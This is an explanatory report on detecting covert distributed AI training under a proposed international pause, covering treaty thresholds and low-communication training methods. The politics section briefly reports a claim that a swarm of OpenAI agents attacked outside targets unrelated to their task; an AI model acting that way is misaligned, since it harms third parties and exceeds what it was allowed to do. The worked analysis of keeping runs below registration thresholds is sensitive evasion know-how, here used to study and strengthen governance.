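# Detecting covert distributed AI training under an international pause: compute and memory thresholds

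## What a training pause would limit, and how training uses chips and memory

An international pause on AI training is a proposed agreement under which states would stop anyone on their territory from training AI models above a set size. No such agreement exists, but several research groups have drafted terms for one. The Technical Governance Team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants to halt work on superhuman AI until developers can do it safely, wrote one of the strictest drafts, a model treaty that would forbid large training runs. It would also require anyone who owned a group of AI chips with more computing speed than 16 Nvidia H100s, a widely used AI chip, to register the group and accept monitoring.

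Registration of this kind assumes that a large training run needs a large, conspicuous building full of chips. Suppose a company or a government breaks the agreement without using such a building. It puts 16 chips in a rented room in each of several dozen towns and connects the rooms over the ordinary internet to train one forbidden model. No room is large enough to need registering. Would the other parties notice, and if they found one of the rooms, could they show what it was for?

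Robi Rahman of MIRI modelled this case in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026). Rahman concluded that such a run is feasible with existing chips and methods, and proposed that registration should depend on a group's memory as well as its speed. Judging that proposal requires some knowledge of how training uses chips, memory and network links.

### The politics in December 2026

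Calls to slow AI development have come largely from inside the industry. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support international work on the tools needed to slow AI development deliberately, which they wrote that the world lacks today. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive made a similar call in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), arguing that AI systems increasingly build their own successors and that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked outside targets unrelated to their task. The heads of OpenAI and SpaceX joined the call the same day, according to the law firm Holland & Knight. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that all four of the biggest laboratories supported a slower pace.

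Pacing is much weaker than a pause. Amodei wrote in September that it "does not mean halting model training", and *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". Anthropic delayed pre-training of its next flagship model by at least six weeks, as UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reported, but smaller research runs continued. Hidden training could still be a problem under pacing. Holland & Knight list a limit on training compute as one form pacing could take, and any such limit between rival states raises the same worry about cheating as a full pause.

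Governments have shown little support for a pause, and none of the arrangements described here caps the size of a training run. Before Chinese President Xi Jinping's visit in September, Donald Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", and a Chinese government spokesperson dismissed Amodei's proposal as unfair, according to KIOS's *Trump and Xi strike cordial tone at summit amid underlying tensions* (2026). The summit produced a regular dialogue and a channel for the two countries to warn each other of AI incidents, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reported that when the two leaders met again in Shenzhen in November, Trump opposed global rules and Xi urged coordination on safety. The White House also has an accord with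 the leading AI companies. At a meeting on 3 December, the signatories agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the year, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*.

### Counting operations

Every proposal uses two units that are easy to confuse. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on real numbers, such as an addition or a multiplication, and the size of a training run is the total number of FLOP it uses. FLOP/s, or FLOP per second, measures the speed of a chip or a group of chips, just as litres per second measures the flow of water.

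An H100 has a rated speed of 989 trillion FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic, the number format used for much training. At that speed, one chip would need about 32 years to perform 10^24 FLOP, the total above which MIRI's draft forbids a training run. A thousand chips would need 12 days. Real runs reach perhaps 40 per cent of the rated speed, so a thousand chips would more likely need about a month.

A treaty can limit total FLOP to define which training runs are forbidden, or limit FLOP/s to identify which groups of chips inspectors should know about. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements or their verification. Only four specify thresholds, and their outright bans on training begin anywhere from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP. This thousandfold range matters a great deal for detection because a hidden run of 10^27 FLOP is a far bigger undertaking than one of 10^24.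 Laws already in force also use FLOP thresholds, but to impose requirements rather than bans. Rahman notes that the EU's AI Act requires safety evaluations above 10^25 FLOP, and that California's SB 53 requires transparency and incident reports from developers who train above 10^26.

### What happens in a training step

A language model is stored as a very long list of numbers called parameters or weights. Training is a step-by-step search for good values, and a large run takes hundreds of thousands of steps.

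In each step, the chips take a batch of text, divided into word fragments called tokens, and run it through the model, which assigns a probability to every possible next token. The loss is a single number that measures how wrong those predictions were. The chips then work backwards through the model to compute the gradient, which is how much the loss would change if each parameter moved slightly. A procedure called the optimizer then shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. The next step starts from the new weights produced by this weight update.

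The cost of all this follows a simple formula, which Rahman also uses:

C = 6 × N × D

Here C is the total FLOP, N the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token, with about two in the forward pass (a multiplication and an addition) and about four in the backward pass. Training a model of 70 billion parameters on 2.4 trillion tokens therefore takes 6 × 70 billion × 2.4 trillion, or almost exactly 10^24 FLOP.

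### Why compute stands in for capability

A treaty to pause training aims to prevent dangerous models, and it uses compute as a proxy. Compute became a proxy because loss falls fairly regularly as developers use more of it, provided that they enlarge the model and the data together. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, writes that loss can forecast how strong a model will be after its pre-training.

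Loss itself could be the measure, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed in November that laboratories base common limits partly on it. That may suit companies that report on themselves, but it is of little use against an evader, because measuring loss requires access to the model. Chips, by contrast, are expensive physical objects that few firms can make. The statistician William Fithian pointed out in an interview with the science magazine Nautilus that they also leave long paper trails in sales records and tax filings.

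The proxy is loose and has become looser. Anthropic's Sam McCandlish disclosed on 4 December that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the state of the art, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. He attributed much of the recent gain to better algorithms, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*. Anthropic now recommends that regulation start at 10^25 FLOP.

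*The Closing Window* (2026) gives two conditions under which a training threshold works. Advanced models must require large, monitored groups of chips, and models below the threshold must remain harmless. As algorithms improve, models below the threshold become less likely to remain harmless. A developer can also break the first condition by spreading a training run across small rooms, even if compute tracks capability perfectly.

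### Pre-training, post-training and inference

The steps described above belong mostly to pre-training, in which the model learns to predict huge amounts of text. Post-training is any further training of an existing model. Much of it is now reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the optimizer reinforces whatever earned a good score. According to Kaplan, post-training teaches models to solve science problems, write code and behave as assistants, and pre-training loss does not reflect any of this. MIRI's draft accordingly sets a separate, lower limit of 10^23 FLOP for post-training.

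Rahman's model covers only pre-training, on the reasoning that this stage needs the most compute and the most communication between chips, so it is the hardest to distribute across sites. An evader who could manage it would find the other stages relatively easy. This is a sensible way to test whether evasion is feasible, but it leaves out an evader who skips pre-training and starts from a model someone else has published.

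Inference is the use of a finished model, for instance to answer a question. It uses only the forward pass, with no gradient or weight update. Most people who want a pause on training do not want to switch off existing models. Researchers who proposed a ten-year pause in October, two of whom spoke to Nautilus, even want manufacturers to produce chips that are good for inference but impractical for training. Lawful inference complicates inspection because it gives the owner of a room full of busy AI chips an innocent explanation.

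### What fills the memory

A chip can calculate quickly only with numbers stored in the fast memory attached to it, called accelerator memory. An H100 has 80 GB of it. During training, the weights take up only a small part of this memory.

Each parameter needs a gradient alongside it. The standard optimizer, Adam, also keeps two running averages per parameter, one of recent gradients and one of their squares, and uses them to decide how far to move. Because single updates are tiny and would vanish in rounding, developers usually keep a second copy of the weights in 32-bit precision and apply the updates to that. In bytes per parameter, the usual accounting looks like this:

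| Held in memory | 16-bit training | 8-bit training |
|---|---|---|
| Weights used in the calculation | 2 | 1 |
| Gradients | 2 | 1 |
| 32-bit copy of the weights | 4 | 4 |
| Average of gradients | 4 | 4 |
| Average of squared gradients | 4 | 4 |
| Total | 16 | 14 |

The configurations in Rahman's model are consistent with these totals. A group of chips with 1,280 GB of memory holds 91 billion parameters in 8-bit training, or about 14 bytes per parameter. A group with 4,000 GB holds 250 billion parameters in 16-bit training, or 16 bytes per parameter.

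The table leaves out activations, the intermediate results of the forward pass that the chips keep for the backward pass. This makes the rule somewhat too low. The size of the activations depends heavily on how much text the chips process at once, and engineers can shrink them by discarding most of them and recalculating them later, which takes extra arithmetic. However, a developer can get below 14 bytes by storing the optimizer's averages in fewer bits or moving them to a server's ordinary memory. So 14 to 16 bytes is a fair figure for the standard recipe, but it is not a physical limit.

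By this rule, training a model of 70 billion parameters takes roughly 980 to 1,120 GB of memory, not counting activations. That requires 13 or 14 H100s. Running the same model in 16-bit form takes about 140 GB, which fits on two H100s.

A slow group of chips can reach any total of FLOP if it runs for long enough, but running longer does not make up for too little memory. The 70-billion-parameter model takes up the same space throughout training. If it does not fit, the developer has to train a smaller model or split the model across several groups of chips, which then have to communicate with each other.

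### Why the chips normally sit together

Developers can share the work among many chips in two ways, and large runs combine them. They can divide the model, so that each chip holds some of the parameters and passes its activations to the next. They can also make several complete copies, called replicas, and give each one different text. The replicas then have to average their gradients before every weight update, or they drift apart into different models.

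The averaging alone makes it hard to train across distant sites. At two bytes per parameter, one set of gradients for a model with 70 billion parameters is 140 GB. A 400 Gbit/s link, which Rahman gives as standard in modern data centres, carries that in about three seconds, while a 100 Mbit/s home connection takes a little over three hours. Over 100,000 training steps, the transfers on the home connection would take 35 years.

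Because of figures like these, people long regarded training over the ordinary internet as impractical, and MIRI's draft relied on that view. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) describes its authors' search for a link speed that would separate data centres from homes. The calculation holds only if the replicas exchange full gradients at every step. Newer methods let them exchange heavily compressed updates at longer intervals, which makes training across the scattered rooms a serious possibility.

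### Forbidding, detecting and proving

A treaty can ban an act without providing a way to detect it, and detecting the act does not by itself prove who did it.

MIRI's draft prohibited this kind of evasion from the start. Its definition of a group of chips included chips at different places "networked to perform workloads together", so the several dozen rooms would have counted as one large, unregistered group. MIRI concedes that the draft was weak on enforcement, because an evader whose room was discovered could deny doing anything prohibited.

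Detection means that another party learns that a run is under way or finds some of the chips. The difficulty depends on the size of the run. Fithian is optimistic, and told Nautilus that training OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra probably took more than 100,000 chips for four to six months, and that nobody could easily pass this off as some other activity. This is persuasive for frontier runs, but an evader could commit a serious breach with a far smaller one. Even if Astra's chips were no faster than H100s, its training run would come to about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, some 500 times the limit in MIRI's draft.

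Proving a violation requires evidence that ties a particular room to a particular forbidden training run, and the run to whoever ordered it, in a form that other governments will accept. A room with 16 H100s is legal on its own, and its owner can say that the chips serve a chatbot. Inspectors must therefore connect that room to the other rooms used in the run, and Rahman doubts that a regulator could always do so.

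Fithian and the philosopher Wesley Holliday assume that the United States and China would each pause only if it could verify that the other had done so. Even a state that keeps the agreement therefore needs a way to show that it has no hidden rooms, which is harder than showing what happens in the buildings it has declared.

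## Which groups of chips the draft agreement would register

Whether a group of chips counts as hidden depends on what its owner had to declare. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), the full text of MIRI's draft, limits the size of training runs and separately requires registration of any group of chips above a certain speed. Scher and colleagues describe their figures as best guesses for negotiators to revise. Rahman calls the draft the most restrictive compute proposal in the literature and therefore tests evasion against it.

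### Limits on training runs

Article IV bans any training run above 10^24 FLOP and any post-training run above 10^23. Training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP need approval, and those below 10^22 do not. The government concerned must report a run that needs approval before it starts to the Coalition Technical Body, the agency that would administer the agreement, and provide the training code, access to the data and an estimate of the total FLOP. Inspectors from both the United States and China must approve the run in writing, on site, after checking that the code uses only methods from an approved list. The agency can ask for copies of the model as it trains and can order a pause if the model shows worrying abilities. It can also make exceptions, even above 10^24 FLOP, for work such as medical technology, self-driving cars and safety evaluations.

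Existing models of any size stay legal, and their owners may post-train them with up to 10^23 FLOP. Without this stricter limit on post-training, a developer could legally add another 10^24 FLOP of reinforcement learning to a finished frontier model.

Nobody knows how much compute it takes to train a dangerous model, and MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* argues that this is a reason to set the limits low. The ban starts slightly below the training compute of near-frontier models from 2025, such as DeepSeek-R1 (about 4 × 10^24 FLOP) and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B (about 5 × 10^24 FLOP). MIRI did not consider those models dangerous in the relevant sense, so the limit leaves some margin.

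The margin is small. MIRI uses an estimate that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given ability to about a third each year, and it expected an agreement to take effect one to two years later. After two years, a run of 10^24 FLOP would match a 2025 run of 9 × 10^24, which is larger than either of those models. MIRI acknowledges this and calls the limit a gamble that 10^24 FLOP will not be enough to train a superintelligence with the methods available when the agreement starts. The 10^22 figure was set high enough that hobbyists will not cross it by accident.

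MIRI gave little weight to ease of detection when it chose the limits. It acknowledges that higher limits would be easier to police, because a run of 10^26 FLOP on 100,000 chips is much more noticeable than a run of 10^24 FLOP on 1,000 chips. Choosing low limits causes much of the difficulty with hidden training, because it bans runs small enough to hide.

### Counting operations in different number formats

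Chips calculate faster with shorter numbers. An H100 performs about twice as many operations per second in 8-bit arithmetic as in 16-bit, so a treaty has to define what counts as one FLOP. Under the draft's rule, inspectors count the operations in the format the developer used, convert them to 16-bit equivalents, and use the higher of the two figures.

If the conversion goes by bit length, as is usual, a 32-bit operation counts as two 16-bit operations and an 8-bit operation as half of one. The 8-bit operation still counts as one, however, because the higher figure applies. A developer therefore reaches the ban after 10^24 operations in 8-bit or 16-bit arithmetic, or half as many in 32-bit.

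The draft instead measures the speed of chips in H100-equivalents, where one unit is the computing speed of one H100. Sixteen H100s run at 15,840 trillion FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic. The draft also expresses this as a "total processing power" of 253,440, which is the speed in trillions of FLOP/s multiplied by the 16 bits in each number. In 8-bit arithmetic the same chips perform 31,680 trillion operations per second, and 31,680 × 8 is again 253,440. So switching to 8-bit arithmetic does not push a group of chips over the registration threshold, but it doubles the FLOP the group can put towards a forbidden run each day.

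### What makes chips one group

The draft agreement would require registration of every "covered chip cluster". The original text defined this as any set or network of AI chips with a combined speed above 16 H100-equivalents. In April 2026, MIRI added a parallel limit on accelerator memory.

The threshold of 16 H100-equivalents measures computing speed, not the number of chips. By Rahman's figures, 50 of Nvidia's older A100 chips fall just under it, at 15.8 H100-equivalents, while a single rack of 72 newer GB200 chips exceeds it about tenfold. Scher and colleagues prefer this measure partly because no clear line separates AI chips from other advanced chips. Any set of chips that could train or run AI models counts if it is fast enough.

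Chips at different addresses can also form one group. The definition joins chips together if they meet any one of three tests.

- They are physically in the same place. This is the easiest test to apply, because an inspector can walk in and count. The owner of 24 H100s in one building cannot avoid registration by leaving the servers unconnected.
- The links between their servers add up to more than 25 Gbit/s. This catches chips in separate buildings that have data-centre connections between them.
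- They are "networked to perform workloads together". This test has no minimum speed and no maximum distance. Two servers on different continents that exchange one update an hour are a single group if they are training the same model.

Scher and colleagues set the dividing line between data centres and homes at 25 Gbit/s so that ordinary users would not meet the test by accident. The several dozen rented rooms would fall well below it, since forty rooms with 100 Mbit/s connections have 4 Gbit/s between them. If the test is read literally, more than 250 such rooms would together exceed 25 Gbit/s, but inspectors would have to find the rooms before they could add up the connections.

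Newer training methods that need little communication also undermine the test. MIRI's *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* treats one of them as an adversarial case because it removes much of the traffic that interconnect limits are meant to block.

Under the remaining test, shared workload, the scattered rooms already counted as one unregistered group before Rahman's work. Two full rooms working together exceed 16 H100-equivalents, so they are an unregistered cluster from their first shared training step, and the operator commits an offence well before the run reaches 10^24 FLOP.

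The gap that MIRI called "a sort of loophole" was therefore in detection. An inspector can count the chips in a room by visiting it, but would need to know what they are computing and for whom to tell whether they share a workload with chips elsewhere.

### Registration and consolidation under Article V

Article V gives governments 120 days to register every covered chip cluster and bring the chips into declared facilities, where the agency can monitor them. The owners would keep their property. Large data centres could stay where they are, under inspection, while the chips in smaller clusters might have to move to a larger facility. Their owners would then use them remotely, as cloud customers already do.

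Scher and colleagues justify this heavy requirement on the grounds that today's chips have few secure features for reporting what they are doing, so inspectors need physical access to them. They think mechanisms able to resist a competent state could take another two to five years to develop, after which new or refitted chips might not need to be in central facilities. Consolidation is also meant to make the chips easier to destroy if a state persists in breaking the agreement.

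Article V forbids owners of medium-sized clusters from dividing them into pieces too small to register, which the 120-day deadline might otherwise tempt them to do. Groups of up to 16 H100-equivalents may stay outside monitored facilities only if their owners do not combine them into a larger cluster or use them for banned training. Owners also may not rotate chips among sites, which could keep every site under the threshold whenever inspectors visited.

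These rules work best against people who already own a cluster when the agreement starts, but someone could also assemble a new one from loose chips. The draft asks governments to make a "reasonable effort" to monitor sales of more than one H100-equivalent and to notice new clusters forming, but it does not require them to register every chip. Scher and colleagues expect few loose chips to remain once governments have catalogued the clusters, and they count on whistleblowers to report some of the rest. A patient evader could exploit this gap by assembling 16 chips in one room through a few small purchases.

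A state that wants to cheat is a bigger problem, because each government would consolidate the chips on its own territory. The agency's inspectors would oversee the process, but Scher and colleagues concede that a country could deliberately undermine it and that consolidation alone may not reassure other countries.

They also consider a slower timetable. Owners of more than 100,000 H100-equivalents would declare their chips in the first 10 days, owners of more than 10,000 in the following 30 days, and smaller owners later. Inspectors could begin with the easy cases, but owners with later deadlines would have more time to hide chips.

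### Why 16, and what one room can do

The notes to Article V give several reasons for the number 16. Few individuals own 16 H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in mid-2025, so the rule would hardly affect hobbyists. A lower number would also make the search harder. Scher and colleagues think data centres with 100,000 chips are easy to find and those with 10,000 are probably still fairly easy. They are unsure about 1,000 and expect difficulty below 100. They say the threshold could be lowered to eight if 16 proves too high.

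The main reason is that 16 chips are too slow to reach the ban in a practical length of time. The calculation needs only the speed of an H100 and the share of that speed achieved in practice. With 16-bit arithmetic at 40 per cent utilisation, the group's effective speed is

16 × 989 × 10^12 × 0.4 = 6.3 × 10^15 FLOP/s

and the time to reach the training limit is

10^24 ÷ (6.3 × 10^15) = 1.6 × 10^8 seconds, or about five years.

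Scher and colleagues give two years, because they assume 8-bit arithmetic at 50 per cent utilisation, which they call realistic but optimistic. The two sets of assumptions give these times for one group of 16 H100s:

| Limit | 16-bit, 40% utilisation | 8-bit, 50% utilisation |
|---|---|---|
| 10^22 FLOP (approval needed) | 18 days | 7 days |
| 10^23 FLOP (post-training ban) | 6 months | 73 days |
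| 10^24 FLOP (training ban) | 5 years | 2 years |

One room therefore poses very little danger of someone training a large model from scratch. MIRI notes that even a two-year run would be unprecedentedly long and that somebody might detect it in that time. One room can pass 10^22 FLOP within weeks without approval, which MIRI accepts because it thinks training at this scale probably poses little risk.

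The middle row is more concerning because an owner who starts from an existing model that fits in the memory of the room's chips could break the post-training limit within months, without any partner sites.

Several rooms of chips working together can train a model from scratch faster than one. Rahman calls each room a node, meaning a self-contained group of chips that works with others over a network. If separation did not slow the nodes, five of them would reach 10^24 FLOP in a year at the slower rate in the table, and 60 would reach it in a month. Separation does slow them, but in Rahman's model, two nodes of 16 H100s each, using 8-bit arithmetic, still pass 10^24 FLOP in about two years.

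How low the registration threshold needs to be depends on the training limit. If the ban starts at 10^24 FLOP, the threshold must also be low, because 64 H100s would break the ban in 15 months, or in six months under the more optimistic assumptions. If the treaty only had to keep frontier training out of any one room, a threshold of 64 chips would be enough and would give inspectors fewer places to monitor, since a room with 16 chips would need about 2,500 years at the slower rate to match a training run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP.

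MIRI writes that clusters of 16 H100s are probably too small to monitor reliably. The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty, which Scher and colleagues cite, left underground nuclear tests legal because they were hard to detect. MIRI's draft instead bans activity that inspectors may miss, and relies on other sources, such as informants and intelligence agencies, to find what inspectors miss.

### Limits in other proposals and in law

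Other plans for a pause would ban only larger training runs. *How to Catch a GPU* compares MIRI's figures with those of Al Ramiah and colleagues, Miotti and colleagues (*A Narrow Path*, 2025), and Aguirre (*Keep the Future Human*, 2025). The conversions to H100-equivalents in the table below use 16-bit speeds.

| Proposal | Approval or licence for training above | Training banned above | Monitoring or licence for chips above | Chip groups banned above |
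|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's draft | 10^22 FLOP | 10^24 FLOP | 16 H100-equivalents | none |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | none given | 10^25 FLOP | none given | none given |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP | 10^17 FLOP/s (about 100 H100-equivalents) | 10^19 FLOP/s (about 10,000) |
| Aguirre | 10^25 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP | 10^18 FLOP/s (about 1,000 H100-equivalents) | 10^20 FLOP/s (about 100,000) |

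The entry for Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) states the threshold more firmly than their paper does. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* mentions 10^25 FLOP only as an example of a ceiling that regulatory proposals often cite. They also considered other measures of a cluster's capacity, including how fast it moves data in and out of memory and between chips. They judged these too complex and variable to trigger a pause, but useful for secondary checks.

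An evader would need enough chips to reach the training limit and enough sites to keep each one below the registration threshold. Under MIRI's draft, reaching the limit within a year would take about 80 H100s in five rooms, assuming 40 per cent utilisation and no losses from the distance between sites. Under either of the proposals with a ban at 10^27 FLOP, it would take about 80,000 H100s on the same assumptions, spread across some 80 sites if each stays just below Aguirre's licensing threshold, or 800 sites under the threshold in *A Narrow Path*.

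The looser proposals are easier to police because they permit far more, including runs up to a thousand times larger than MIRI would allow, so being easier to police does not make them better. An evader who just crosses MIRI's limit of 10^24 FLOP has also achieved less than one who crosses 10^27, and may need to go well past 10^24 to obtain anything dangerous.

Existing laws use similar compute thresholds to impose milder requirements. The EU AI Act's duties begin at 10^25 FLOP and include red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour. California's SB 53 applies above 10^26 FLOP and carries penalties of up to $1 million. US Executive Order 14110, in force from October 2023 to January 2025, required developers to report training runs above 10^26 FLOP and disclose their security and risk management practices. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, its reporting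 threshold was 10^23 FLOP. MIRI's ban would begin at 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the EU threshold.

Any such number will need revising as algorithms improve. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest that an expert panel should lower the limits when a model reaches a given standard with less compute than its predecessors needed. They point out that the European Commission can already update the AI Act's FLOP thresholds without full parliamentary approval. MIRI's draft lets the head of its agency change either the FLOP limits or the size of a covered chip cluster immediately if delay would be a security risk. The change lapses after 30 days unless the Executive Council approves it. The council at first consists of the United States and China, and either country can veto the change.

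## How one model can be trained across many distant sites

In ordinary data-parallel training, the replicas average their gradients at every step so that their weights stay identical. Training over slow links became practical when researchers let the weights differ for several steps before synchronizing them.

### Training alone, then averaging

The simplest version is local SGD, named after stochastic gradient descent, the most basic optimizer. Each replica trains on its own share of the text for H steps without communicating with the others. All the replicas then average their weights and continue training from the average. If H is 100, they communicate a hundredth as often as they would if they synchronized after every step.

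Averaging replicas can produce a model that is worse than any of them. Rahman compares two replicas to walkers descending parallel valleys with a hill between them. The midpoint of their positions may lie on the hill. The risk grows with the number of replicas and with how long they train between synchronizations.

DiLoCo, short for distributed low-communication training, reduces this loss of quality. Arthur Douillard and others introduced it in 2023. It treats each replica's total change over H steps as if it were one large gradient, and feeds the average of those changes to a second optimizer. Let θ_old be the weights that all M replicas started from, and θ_m the weights that replica m reached after H steps alone. The update is then

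Δ_m = θ_old − θ_m

Δ = (Δ_1 + Δ_2 + … + Δ_M) ÷ M

v_new = β × v_old + Δ

θ_new = θ_old − α × (Δ + β × v_new)

Each replica calculates how far its weights have moved, and the replicas average these movements. They add the average to v, a running total of earlier averages that decays each round, and then shift the shared weights by a combination of the new average and v. The constant α sets the size of the shift, and β sets how slowly v decays. When α is 1 and β is 0, the rule reduces to plain averaging, as in local SGD.

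The memory term, called momentum, lowers the model's loss. In *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining*, Sarfi, Thérien and colleagues (2025) trained a 512-million-parameter model on eight replicas with H at 15. DiLoCo reached a loss of 2.76 with momentum and 2.87 without it. Averaging gradients at every step gave 2.69, so momentum closed more than half of the gap.

DiLoCo's loss of quality at larger sizes is less settled. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), a review by a research institute that tracks AI trends, reports that DiLoCo's inventors went up to 500 steps between exchanges with only a small loss of performance. The number of replicas matters more. In scaling-law experiments by Charles and others (2025), going from one replica to eight did as much harm as cutting the training compute by a factor of 1.5. Epoch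 AI extends this trend, naively by its own account, to the equivalent of a sixfold cut in compute at 10,000 nodes. Rahman infers from the same experiments that the loss shrinks as models grow, because the replicas of a large model follow more similar paths.

### Sending updates in portions

DiLoCo reduces total traffic, but every H steps the replicas still stop and wait while they exchange a complete set of changes all at once. Streaming DiLoCo, a 2025 refinement, divides the weights into portions and exchanges them at different times. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) used 24 portions and exchanged each one every 24 steps, so one portion was exchanged at every step. This keeps total traffic the same but cuts the peak to about a twenty-fourth.

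Each replica also keeps training after it sends a portion, and it applies the combined update when that arrives a few steps later. The update is slightly out of date by then, but short delays barely affect the model's quality. As long as a transfer takes less time than the training that runs alongside it, the slow link wastes almost no computing time.

### Compressing the updates

Developers can also shrink each update by rounding its numbers to fewer bits (quantization) or sending only the most important numbers (sparsification). Both methods lose information, but error feedback recovers most of it by having each replica keep a running total of what it has not yet sent.

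SparseLoCo, the method that Sarfi and colleagues developed, combines these steps with DiLoCo's long intervals. After H steps alone, a replica does the following:

1. It multiplies its store of unsent changes by 0.95 and adds the new changes.
2. It divides the result into blocks of 4,096 numbers and picks the largest few in each block, counting large negative numbers as large.
3. It rounds each chosen number to one of four values, which takes 2 bits, and sends it with its position in the block.
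4. It subtracts what it sent from the store and keeps the rest for the next round.

A parameter that moves slightly in the same direction round after round therefore builds up in the store until it is large enough to send. Sarfi and colleagues found that this store has much the same effect as DiLoCo's momentum, and SparseLoCo drops the separate momentum term. Adding sparsification to DiLoCo while keeping that term gave poor results.

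The table shows their results for the 512-million-parameter model, trained on 10 billion tokens. The last column is the size of an update multiplied by the number of exchanges.

| Method | One update | Exchanges | Final loss | Sent per replica |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging at every step, 16-bit | 1.02 GB | 2,445 | 2.69 | 2,500 GB |
| DiLoCo, 8-bit | 512 MB | 163 | 2.76 | 84 GB |
| SparseLoCo, 3.12% of numbers sent | 17.2 MB | 163 | 2.70 | 2.8 GB |
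| SparseLoCo, 0.78% of numbers sent | 5.5 MB | 163 | 2.79 | 0.9 GB |

The third row shows almost the same loss as ordinary training, with about 1/900 of the traffic. However, these models were small. The largest in the study had 2 billion parameters.

Compression ratios depend on the developer's starting number format. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, used SparseLoCo on a much larger model and reported a ratio of more than 146. They sent 64 numbers from each block of 4,096, using 2 bits for each value and 12 for its position, or 896 bits per block. The uncompressed block takes 131,072 bits in 32-bit format, which is 146 times as much, but only 73 times as much in 16-bit format.

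### An example at 100 Mbit/s

Suppose two rooms, each with 16 H100s, train a model of 90 billion parameters, about the largest that fits in one room's memory under the standard recipe. The rooms use 8-bit arithmetic at 40 per cent utilisation, and each processes 192 passages of 2,048 tokens per step, the batch size in Covenant-72B. A step takes about 17 seconds, and 30 steps take 8.4 minutes.

A full update in 16-bit format is 90 billion × 2 bytes, or 180 GB. A link of 100 Mbit/s carries 12.5 MB per second, so the transfer takes

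180 GB ÷ 12.5 MB/s = 14,400 seconds, or four hours.

In 32-bit format it would take eight hours. With the compression from Covenant-72B, the update shrinks to about 2.5 GB and takes 3.3 minutes.

| Exchange | Training between exchanges | Transfer | Time spent training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every step, full 16-bit update | 17 seconds | 4 hours | 0.1% |
| Every 30 steps, full 16-bit update | 8.4 minutes | 4 hours | 3% |
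| Every 30 steps, compressed | 8.4 minutes | 3.3 minutes | 72% |
| Every 30 steps, compressed, sent during training | 8.4 minutes | 3.3 minutes, overlapped | nearly 100% |

Compression and long intervals between synchronizations together bring the transfer time below the training time here, though neither would be enough alone. Overlapping the transfer with training removes most of the remaining delay.

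Exchanging sparse updates takes longer with more rooms. In ordinary averaging, replicas can pass partial sums around a ring, so each one sends and receives about two updates' worth of data however many take part. Sparse updates are harder to combine this way because each replica picks different positions. In Covenant-72B, every participant therefore downloaded everyone else's update. With ten rooms, each room's nine downloads would take half an hour at 100 Mbit/s, and the operator would need faster connections, a longer interval between exchanges or another way of combining updates.

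### Coping with lost and unequal nodes

In all the methods so far, one failed or slow node holds up the rest. Decoupled DiLoCo, which Google researchers published in April 2026, removes the need to wait for every replica. A central program, running on ordinary processors rather than AI chips, keeps the shared copy of the weights. Each replica trains at its own pace and reports its progress to this program. When a portion of the weights is due for an update, the program needs reports from only a minimum number of replicas, which can be as low as one. If there is time to spare, it then waits for a short grace period so that others can join.

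The program gives more weight to replicas that have processed more tokens since their last update. It gives an absent replica a weight of zero, and the replica catches up when it returns.

Douillard and colleagues tested this on a model of 5 billion parameters with eight replicas. They simulated the failures expected in a run on 1.2 million chips if each chip broke down once a year. The system spent 88 per cent of its time on useful work, compared with 58 per cent for ordinary data-parallel training that could drop failed chips. Their average scores on text benchmarks were 69.8 and 69.7.

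In another test they mixed two generations of Google's chips, whose speeds differed by 18 per cent, and added further random variation. The grace period turned out to be essential:

| Rule for combining updates | Time on useful work | Text score | Image score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait for all eight replicas | 84% | 54.4 | 37.6 |
| Proceed with any one | 100% | 51.4 | 25.7 |
| Proceed with any one, after a grace period | 100% | 55.3 | 37.0 |

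Decoupled DiLoCo matched the benchmark scores of ordinary training at 2, 5 and 9 billion parameters with eight replicas. This looks better than the 1.5-fold penalty in the scaling-law experiments, but benchmark scores are noisy and can hide a small difference in loss. The tests ran over Google's own data-centre network with simulated failures, so they are good evidence that training can tolerate unreliable and mismatched machines, but weaker evidence that it would work over home internet connections.

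### Splitting one model over several nodes

Every method above assumes that a node can hold the whole model. If it cannot, the developer can use pipeline parallelism, which divides the model's layers into consecutive stages and puts each stage on a different node. The first node runs a passage of text through its layers and sends the activations to the second, which runs them through its own layers, and so on. The gradients then pass back through the nodes in reverse order. The developer feeds in a stream of small batches to keep the nodes busy, although some are still idle while the pipeline fills and empties.

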